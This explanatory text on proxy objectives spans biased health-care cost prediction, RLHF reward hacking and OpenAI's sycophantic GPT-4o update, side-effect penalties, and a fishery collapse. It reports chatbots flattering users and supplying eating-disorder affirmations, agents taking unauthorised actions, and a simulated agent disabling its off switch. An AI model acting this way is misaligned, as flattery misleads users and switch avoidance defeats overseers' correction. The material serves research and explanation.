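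For some decisions, insurers need to predict cost itself. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) lists setting premiums, holding reserves and risk adjustment, which pays health plans more for members who are likely to be expensive. Better predictions for these purposes can help patients. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) cites evidence that poor predictions for high-need patients have led Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, to underpay those patients' health plans. But *From Data to Wisdom* warns that predicted spending alone may be a poor way to choose who gets additional care.

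The defence is weaker for care management, even if the only aim is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent emergencies and hospital stays, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer that wanted savings should therefore have predicted avoidable cost. In the experiment above, the model that predicted it captured more avoidable cost than the total-cost model, and its top group had a higher share of Black patients. The model that predicted illness captured almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model.

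Avoidable cost is as easy to audit as total cost because both are calculated from the same claims. The advantages of billing data therefore don't justify using total spending to allocate care.

### Choosing a target

Later researchers have looked for ways to choose a better target before a system is used. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, was enough to show which of the three targets in the original experiment was least biased. This could greatly reduce the data needed for the check, but the check can only compare targets that someone has thought of and recorded.

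Even a direct measure of health can mislead if earlier decisions affected it. Suppose a patient stays out of hospital because a nurse calls every week. A model trained on that patient's record may rate similar people as low-risk and recommend that they not receive the calls. The model should instead predict what would happen without the extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this problem and ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

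Under certain assumptions, developers can fix the problem by training the model only on patients who did not receive the extra care. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether eleven language models from OpenAI and Anthropic would do this, or something equivalent, when asked to write prediction software. When given no hint, the six older models never handled the problem correctly in their health-care programs, and the five newer models did so in only 2 percent of theirs.

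In 40 percent of their health-care responses, the newer models mentioned in the explanation that past decisions affected the outcomes, but wrote code that did not adequately account for this. In some responses, they openly stated that they were predicting outcomes under past decisions. The newer models almost always wrote suitable code when the prompt described the extra care and the purpose of the predictions. As with the coding agents' shortcuts, models that could describe a condition did not always account for it in their work.

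Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models would avoid a proxy such as cost, which has no comparably simple fix. But the models' choices are likely to matter, because people tend to accept them. Zhang and Coston cite a study in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that were randomly assigned preferences about outcome measures, comparison methods and similar choices. The analysts followed those preferences 86 percent of the time.

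## A chatbot trained on users' approval

Billing records could not show the care that patients needed and never got. Chatbot developers can ask people which answers they prefer instead of relying on old records. They use these ratings to teach a language model qualities that no automatic test can check, such as clarity or tact. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' approval and withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

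### From ratings to a reward

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences by giving each answer a score. They fit the scores to this rule:

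chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A one-point lead makes it 73 percent, and a two-point lead makes it 88 percent.

Developers then train the chatbot much as they train coding agents, except that the reward model's score replaces the test result. The reward model can score answers that no person has read, so training can continue far beyond the original ratings. But people prefer answers for many reasons that depend on the context, and the reward model reduces these reasons to one number. Wang and colleagues argue that training then exploits features that often accompanied approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

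### A penalty for drifting

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that a chatbot trained only to raise the score eventually produces nonsense. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

objective = average score − β × KL

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. The developers calculate it by taking the logarithm of how many times more likely each of the new model's answers has become, then averaging over all the answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. The developers choose β, which sets how strict the penalty is.

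The penalty crudely protects qualities the ratings don't cover, without anyone having to list them. For example, the model already writes grammatically and mostly keeps to the subject before this training, and raters may never think to reward either.

The KL penalty is crude because it depends on how unusual a change is, not how harmful it is. Gibberish gets a large penalty because the starting model almost never produces it, while flattery gets a small one because it is common in human writing. Suppose the starting model sides with the user in 20 percent of disputes, and training raises this to 60 percent without changing anything else. The KL for those conversations is only 0.38, compared with 1.4 for generating ten answers and always keeping the one with the highest score.

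### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with its update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It adds that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the several reward signals the company combines. These reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

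Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). Neither account explains what the primary signal measured or how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings.

A new signal can have this effect even if no one removes the old one. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8.

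| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |

At the higher weight, training starts to reinforce flattery, although the primary signal still favours honesty.

OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results from users and decided to launch.

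The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

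The user trial could hardly have exposed the fault because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, which reflect the same kind of approval used in training. Health-care developers had the same problem when they checked cost predictions against actual costs. The warning came from testers who judged the model's behaviour for themselves.

### When approval stops tracking benefit

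A thumbs-up is good evidence of a helpful answer only if the user can judge the answer and isn't merely pleased to hear agreement. How well users can judge depends on the subject. Someone who asks for a recipe can find out the same evening whether it works, but someone who asks whether to confront a sister may never learn what better advice would have achieved. People can also misjudge what they see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

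Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots agree with people who ask for personal advice. They report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The gap appears to be 49 percentage points, which would be much larger than a 49 percent increase. The Decoder describes a chart from the study in which humans endorse 39 percent of actions and the models' rates are 38 to 55 percentage points higher, so even the least agreeable model would endorse actions about twice as often as people do.

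In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer. According to 51 percent of the models' responses, the writer was not at fault.

The researchers also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some talked to a version made sycophantic, and others to one that was not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. The published version of the study covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports that even a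 single conversation had such effects.

These experiments measured intentions immediately after a conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. The researchers chose fairly ambiguous conflicts for the live study, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Either way, a developer who compared the two versions by user satisfaction would have picked the sycophantic one, as OpenAI did.

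Only the user rates the answer, so the ratings also leave out the other person in the conflict. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned that person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. Even a user who judges perfectly what is good for them might approve of advice that hurts a friend.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had studied the general problem several years before the update. They wanted to know how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It picked one answer from each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

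They used two methods of optimisation. The first, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The second is reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation lowers the score. This β is unrelated to the strictness of the penalty. Both must be estimated, and they differ between the two methods.

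For best-of-n, the gold score at distance d is αd − βd². It peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

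Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

One of Gao and colleagues' examples of best-of-n sampling uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 described a tornado, which the smaller reward model scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. But the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The gold model is only another reward model, so the curves show how the smaller model, its copy, diverges from it. They don't measure how the gold model diverges from what people need. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that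 their experiment leaves out errors in the human ratings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, M. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and KL)

In the theoretical model, training picks an answer from a large collection of answers that vary randomly in quality. With more comparisons, training can pick from more answers, but the best of a million random draws is only a little better than the best of a thousand. By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the KL worth allowing and raises the achievable improvement by about 41 percent. The rule closely fitted the results of experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

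As with the billing records, more data of the same kind would not remove a bias such as raters' liking for flattery.

### Errors that the penalty misses

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines which errors in a reward model the KL penalty can guard against. It treats the score as the true value of an answer plus an error. The penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

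Suppose the reward model overrates one in a billion of the starting model's answers by 1,000 points, and training makes such answers a million times as common, so they appear once in a thousand. The average score rises by a full point, although almost every answer is the same as before and KL is only about 0.013. If even rarer answers have even larger errors, training can get the same gain with a smaller penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, the score can rise without limit while KL approaches zero and the answers are no better than the starting model's.

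If extreme errors are rare enough, and the errors are unrelated to the true value of the answers, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. The two open reward models that the researchers tested appeared to have light-tailed errors of this kind, which makes the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that case were related to true value, so the answers with the most inflated scores also tended to be bad.

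Sycophancy seems to involve errors of this kind. Agreement misleads raters most when the user is wrong, which is also when it does the most harm. These errors don't have to be extreme or rare, so finding light tails in a reward model gives little assurance that it doesn't reward flattery.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose a proxy, and define one as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the behaviour of some ordinary starting policy. A proxy is hackable if maximising it gives a worse result than that policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally, but cars trained to maximise it blocked the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left the drivers waiting to join it at a standstill.

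They prove a guarantee for systems that stay close to the starting policy. If r is the correlation, and gains are in standard deviations, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

χ², or chi-squared divergence, is another measure of how far behaviour has moved. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing.

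χ² penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does, because it uses the ratio of the probabilities instead of the logarithm of that ratio. The one-in-a-billion answers above would have a χ² of about 1,000. In the chatbot experiment, where a larger reward model represented the true reward, the benefit was modest. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94.

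Penalties on drift worked better when they measured the situations a system reaches rather than its individual actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy put too much weight on saving money. Slightly smaller doses barely changed the distribution of actions, but over time they moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the situations reached improved on the starting policy there, while penalties on individual actions did not. The distinction matters for chatbots that hold long conversations or use tools, because small changes can add up there too. But all of these penalties would be small for flattery that is already common in the starting model.

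### The case for learning from people

Learned goals can capture standards that nobody knows how to write down. Few people could define what makes a letter of condolence kind, but most could choose the kinder of two. A reward model trained on such choices can score letters that no one has rated. It may not need an enormous number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models began to do noticeably better than chance after about 2,000, although these were labeled by a gold model, without the inconsistency of human raters.

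Developers can also retrain the reward model on new ratings collected at intervals. These ratings cover the kinds of answers that the chatbot now gives, including those that exploited the previous reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds with fresh ratings would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, and they did not test the prediction.

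OpenAI reversed its mistake within days, whereas a Saxon forester might have waited decades to see one. User feedback after the release helped the company recognise the problem, so people who had approved of individual answers may still have objected to the chatbot's overall behaviour. The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch.

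OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with bad advice that they never find out was bad, and it still leaves out the views of the other people involved. Developers could also collect ratings from people outside the quarrel. The Reddit readers who blamed the writers had no stake in it, so they could recognise the fault that the chatbots excused. Training on such judgements would bring in some of what users' approval misses, although the readers had heard only one side of the story.

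## A robot that infers what matters from the state of a room

Raters can only judge the answers they see. People also show what they care about by how they keep the places where they live and work. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) ask in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* whether a robot could use this evidence to infer conditions that its instructions leave out.

In the main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. She has been walking around the room herself, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she might well have broken it by now.

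### How much an intact vase shows

Suppose the robot begins with even odds that people in the house care about the vase. If they care, the vase always survives when someone crosses the room. If they don't, it survives each crossing with probability one half. After five crossings:

odds that they care = 1 × 1 / (1/2)⁵ = 32 to 1

The probability that they care is therefore 32/33, or about 0.97.

This result depends on how easily a careless person would have broken the vase. If the chance were one in ten per crossing, the vase would survive five careless crossings 59 percent of the time, and the probability that people care would be only 0.63. If the vase stood in a corner where nobody walks, it would survive whether or not people cared, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

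Weak evidence can be enough to act on. If going around the vase takes two extra seconds, the detour is worthwhile at 0.63, and probably at 0.5 too, unless the vase is worth almost nothing.

### Reconstructing what Alice did

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies the same reasoning to every feature of a room at once. Its designers supply a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. The algorithm assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features and infers the weights.

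It also assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chooses the better action. The chance that she takes an action is proportional to e raised to the total reward she can expect afterwards. With two options, this is the rule that reward models use for raters' choices. If walking around the vase is worth three points more than walking through it, she walks around it about 95 percent of the time.

For any set of weights, the algorithm can then calculate how likely the present room is, by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to it. It adjusts the weights to make the present room as likely as possible, with some preference for weights that were plausible beforehand. Finally, it combines the inferred reward with the instruction:

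final reward = inferred reward + λ × written reward

The number λ sets how much the instruction counts relative to the inferred reward. The two often conflict, because the inferred reward tends to favour leaving the room as it is, while the instruction usually requires some change.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five grid worlds, simple simulations where a robot moves between squares. They compared a robot using it with one that followed only the written reward, one that was also penalized for any change in the room's features, and one that was penalized for making other states of the world harder to reach.

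| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to collect | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, full instruction | Passes | Partly | Partly | Passes |
| Batteries, partial instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
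| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that was penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The inference algorithm gave no weight to the train's position, which changed no matter what Alice did.

The battery test involves a side effect that Alice wants. The train stops if nobody replaces its battery, but the partial instruction mentions only the purple door. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. The inference algorithm correctly inferred from a room with a running train and one battery missing that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, since a wish to get rid of them would explain the missing one almost as well. This mistake did no harm here, but it could if someone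 asked the same robot to look after the spare batteries.

In the apple test, the written reward was zero. The robot saw two apples in a basket and began harvesting more. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether people would want this, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. It found no evidence about the vase, so it gave the vase a weight near zero and broke it. That weight amounts to assuming that Alice didn't care about the vase, when she might have cared a great deal.

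### Uncertainty about the past

The last failure occurred only because the robot had been told where Alice started. When Shah and colleagues told it that she could have started anywhere, it considered pasts in which she had to walk around the distant vase, and it left the vase intact. In the other tests, this uncertainty weakened some of the inferences but didn't change whether the robot succeeded.

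The algorithm must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two steps could serve many purposes. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates what Alice wants done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to collect only two apples, it infers that she didn't want apples very much.

An overestimate also makes the robot too confident. In the earlier calculation, an intact vase after one crossing justifies a probability of only 0.67, but a robot that assumes five crossings will arrive at 0.97. Here the error makes the robot more careful. It would be more worrying if the error led the robot to conclude that a tap was leaking on purpose because nobody had fixed it.

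### From grid worlds to simulated bodies

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces this calculation with sampling. Its algorithm simulates backwards from the present, using neural networks trained to predict the action and earlier state that led to a given state.

The algorithm then simulates forwards from the reconstructed past, using its current guess about what the person wants. Suppose it guesses that Alice wants the vase broken. The backward simulation contains an intact vase, because the present room does, but in the forward simulation she breaks it. The algorithm lowers the reward for a broken vase to reduce this mismatch. Another network learns the features, so nobody has to list them.

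Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies. They gave the algorithm one or more snapshots of a trained controller's behaviour instead of a reward. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned to balance it in roughly the same way, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. The result is less remarkable than learning from a photograph would be, because the snapshot included the speed of each joint.

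A much simpler method, which rewarded the body for staying close to the snapshot, sometimes did better than the full algorithm. For running backwards, it scored 12,443 from one snapshot, compared with 5,730 for the full algorithm and 13,361 for the original controller, which had learned from the true reward. But the simpler method failed to reproduce the balancing and scored only 6 out of 1,000 at keeping a pendulum upright. The full algorithm averaged 303 on the pendulum over three runs, with a standard error of 299, which suggests that one run succeeded and two failed.

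These experiments show that a single state can contain a surprising amount of information about behaviour. They are weaker evidence about background conditions, because each controller was performing a single task or skill, while a real room reflects many unfinished tasks. When the researchers repeated the earlier grid-world tests with the features supplied, the new method succeeded wherever the exact algorithm had. They did not test whether it avoids side effects in the more complex simulations.

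### A written reward as evidence

Giving an instruction is also an action, so a robot can treat Alice's instruction as evidence of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight in.

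Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the situations she had in mind. In symbols, if her true reward is w, the chance that she writes the reward v is:

P(v | w) = e^(β × U) / Z(w)

U is the average amount of true reward that a robot following v would earn in those situations. β reflects how good Alice is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up e^(β × U) over every reward she could have written, so that the probabilities total 1. The robot then reverses the calculation with Bayes' rule:

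P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × U) / Z(w)

Since Alice's situations contain no lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there. The formula gives the robot no basis for choosing between them. The robot infers that Alice prefers dirt to grass, and that her reward contains no information about lava.

The robot still has to plan cautiously. Suppose crossing the lava takes six steps, going around takes ten, and the robot loses one point per step. The true effect of lava might be a loss of 20 points, no change or a gain of 20 points, all equally likely.

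| Route | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −26 | −6 |
| Around it | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives into the lava, because the possible bonus cancels out the possible harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The sorting also made it harder for the cautious robot to work out what Alice might want and how unsure it should be.

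This approach protects the vase that Alice never walked past, if the instruction was also written without vases in mind. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Inverse reward design also doesn't help if the vase was in the room when Alice wrote the instruction and she forgot about it, which is when the state of the room is most useful. The method assumes that her reward was roughly right for that room, so it treats breaking the vase as acceptable.

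### Charging for lost options

Researchers have also tried to protect background conditions without working out what people want. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the robot's reward when its actions move the world away from a baseline. The penalty should be large enough to make the robot walk around a vase, but small enough to let it break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

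A penalty for anything irreversible would be too crude, because breaking one vase would cost as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how many options the robot closes off:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states of max(R_baseline − R_now, 0)

R measures how easily the robot can reach a state. It is 1 for the robot's current state, falls with each step needed to reach a state, and is 0 if the robot can never get there. In the simplest version, R is 1 for any state the robot can reach, however many steps it takes. If a room has two vases, breaking one puts half of the room's possible states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three quarters out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

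Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of extra goals and compares how well it could pursue each one after an action with how well it could after doing nothing:

penalty = sum over the goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Q is the most reward the robot could expect to earn on that goal. The goals can be random, because damage to the world tends to affect many goals. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the robot from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later extended the method to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, using only one random goal.

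The formula penalises gains in the robot's options as well as losses. A robot that avoids its off switch keeps more options than one that lets people turn it off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from avoiding the switch. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

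### The choice of baseline

A penalty for change needs something to compare the world with, and each choice can lead the robot to do something absurd.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the world with | Possible bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot began | The robot takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never acted | The robot saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back |
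| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot spills coffee in a car it is driving, because doing nothing would have caused a crash anyway |

The stepwise baseline worked best in both groups' experiments, but on its own it misses delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it falls, the new baseline already includes the fall. The robot must therefore also simulate what would happen next with and without its action.

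With this baseline, attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. An agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two of them, disabling the off switch in one and putting the rescued vase back in the other. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed with their baseline and a penalty on gains, so these design choices probably mattered more than the difference between states and goals.

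Turner and colleagues also explain what each baseline assumes about the world. The starting-state baseline fits a world that someone has already arranged well. The inaction baseline fits one where processes already under way will produce good results. The stepwise baseline allows people to keep adjusting things in response to the robot. All three therefore rely on something like Shah and colleagues' observation, but they protect the whole arrangement, including parts that nobody cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that holding every unmentioned attribute constant prevents overoptimisation, but they expect such penalties to remain hard to make robust.

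Krakovna and colleagues in turn criticise Shah and colleagues' method for using the starting state as its baseline, and predict that it would interfere with changes the robot didn't cause. The toy train is some evidence against this, since the algorithm left the train running. But the algorithm had a feature for each position of the train and an accurate model of how the train moves. A robot without a model of how sushi restaurants work might well infer that people want the sushi to stay on the belt.

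### What a room cannot reveal

People have no influence over some of the conditions they need most, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues point out that their algorithm would not infer that oxygen matters, because no one has visibly gone out of their way to keep it there. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. A penalty for lost options could protect the oxygen, because removing it would make many states unreachable.

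Other features of the world persist even though people dislike them. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An algorithm that overestimates Bob's free time will conclude that he doesn't mind the mess. Similarly, a system using the health-care records would treat Carol's missed appointments as a sign that she prefers less care if it assumed she could have attended every appointment she wanted.

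These errors come from the model of human behaviour, and more observations won't necessarily correct them. A mess that has lasted a year looks more deliberate to the robot than one that has lasted a day. The model also assumes that one person arranged everything. In a shared house, the vase may be intact because one resident loves it and the others put up with it, or because the landlord forbids anyone to move it.

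### Language-model agents

A language model doesn't learn from human text which folder a particular office relies on, so evidence from its surroundings still matters. Suppose a folder has survived five clean-ups of a shared drive, and each clean-up had a one-half chance of removing an unwanted folder. The vase calculation then applies unchanged.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents notice when they should hold back. In one task, the records an agent retrieves carry a tag that forbids including them in routine summaries. The request doesn't mention this restriction, so the agent has to notice the tag and raise it with the user. In another task, the instruction itself includes deleting the user's whole working directory. The agent should refuse that part and complete the rest.

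*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents cause side effects in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Across 11 models, 15.2 percent of runs included an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting someone the user hadn't intended. The rate was 12.8 percent among runs that achieved the user's goal, so a score based only on task completion would have missed most of the problem. The rate was 38.8 percent when the trap was an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4 percent for the other kinds of trap.

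Developers have also adapted the idea of protecting options. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a penalty inspired by attainable utility preservation to restrain language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It also describes a widely used standard that lets developers label a tool as "read-only" or "destructive". These labels are only advisory, and they don't show whether the user wants a particular file deleted. The agent could ask, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped robots would. But in the tests reported in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, which included new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained agents had learned to ask.

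## A fishery limited by the growth of its stock

An AI agent can ask its user which contact they mean, but asking won't reveal how many cod a fleet can safely catch, because that depends on how fast cod grow and breed. A fleet ordered to land as much as possible has a goal, fixed in advance, that leaves out the fish remaining in the sea, much as the timber order left out the soil. A catch limit based on how fast the stock grows brings those fish into the goal. Canada managed the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador under such limits from 1977, but the stock still collapsed within about fifteen years.

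### The largest catch a stock can replace

The simplest model assumes that a stock's growth depends only on its size. N is the weight of fish in the sea, K is the weight at which the stock would settle without fishing, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock:

yearly growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

A small stock adds little because few fish are breeding, and a stock near K adds little because the fish compete for food. The formula can also be written as (r/K) × N × (K − N). Since N and K − N always add up to K, their product is largest when they are equal, so growth peaks when N is half of K:

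maximum sustainable yield = r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4

Suppose K is 1,000,000 tonnes and r is 0.4 a year.

| Fish in the sea (tonnes) | Yearly growth (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 750,000 | 75,000 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 250,000 | 75,000 |
| 100,000 | 36,000 |

The stock can grow by at most 100,000 tonnes a year, so a fixed quota of 120,000 tonnes is more than it can replace at any size. Fishing at that quota empties a stock of 500,000 tonnes in about 13 years. The decline starts slowly, with 393,000 tonnes left after five years. After ten years, the remaining 221,000 tonnes grow by only 69,000 tonnes a year, and the fleet catches the rest in less than three years.

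A fixed quota of exactly 100,000 tonnes is hardly safer. If a bad year cuts the stock to 400,000 tonnes, growth falls to 96,000, and the unchanged quota pushes the stock down a little faster every year. A better rule is to take a fixed share of the stock, such as 20 percent. At 400,000 tonnes the fleet would take only 80,000, and the stock would recover.

To use that rule, managers have to know how many fish there are. If they think the stock is twice its true size, the 20 percent they mean to catch is really 40 percent. That equals r, the stock's maximum growth rate, which it approaches only when it is very small, so the stock dwindles towards nothing.

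### How scientists estimated the stock

*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), a report for the fisheries minister, states that the northern cod yielded about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. European trawlers then began fishing the offshore banks where the cod gather to spawn. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to less than a fifth of that by 1978.

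In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and set out to rebuild the stock. Its scientists later settled on a cautious fishing rate called F0.1. At this rate, a little more fishing adds a tenth as much to the catch from each young fish as it would in an unfished stock. F0.1 meant landing about 20 percent of the fishable stock a year according to Harris, or 16 percent according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament.

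The scientists estimated past cod numbers from catch records. Once nearly all the cod born in a given year have died, the number that boats caught, plus an allowance for natural deaths, shows roughly how many there once were. This doesn't work for cod that are still alive. For those, the scientists had two other indicators, the catch rates of commercial trawlers and a yearly survey by research vessels.

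*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, describes how the government's scientists combined the survey with the catch rates. The survey always gave a lower estimate of the stock than the catch rates did, and the scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two, although they had no grounds for weighting them equally.

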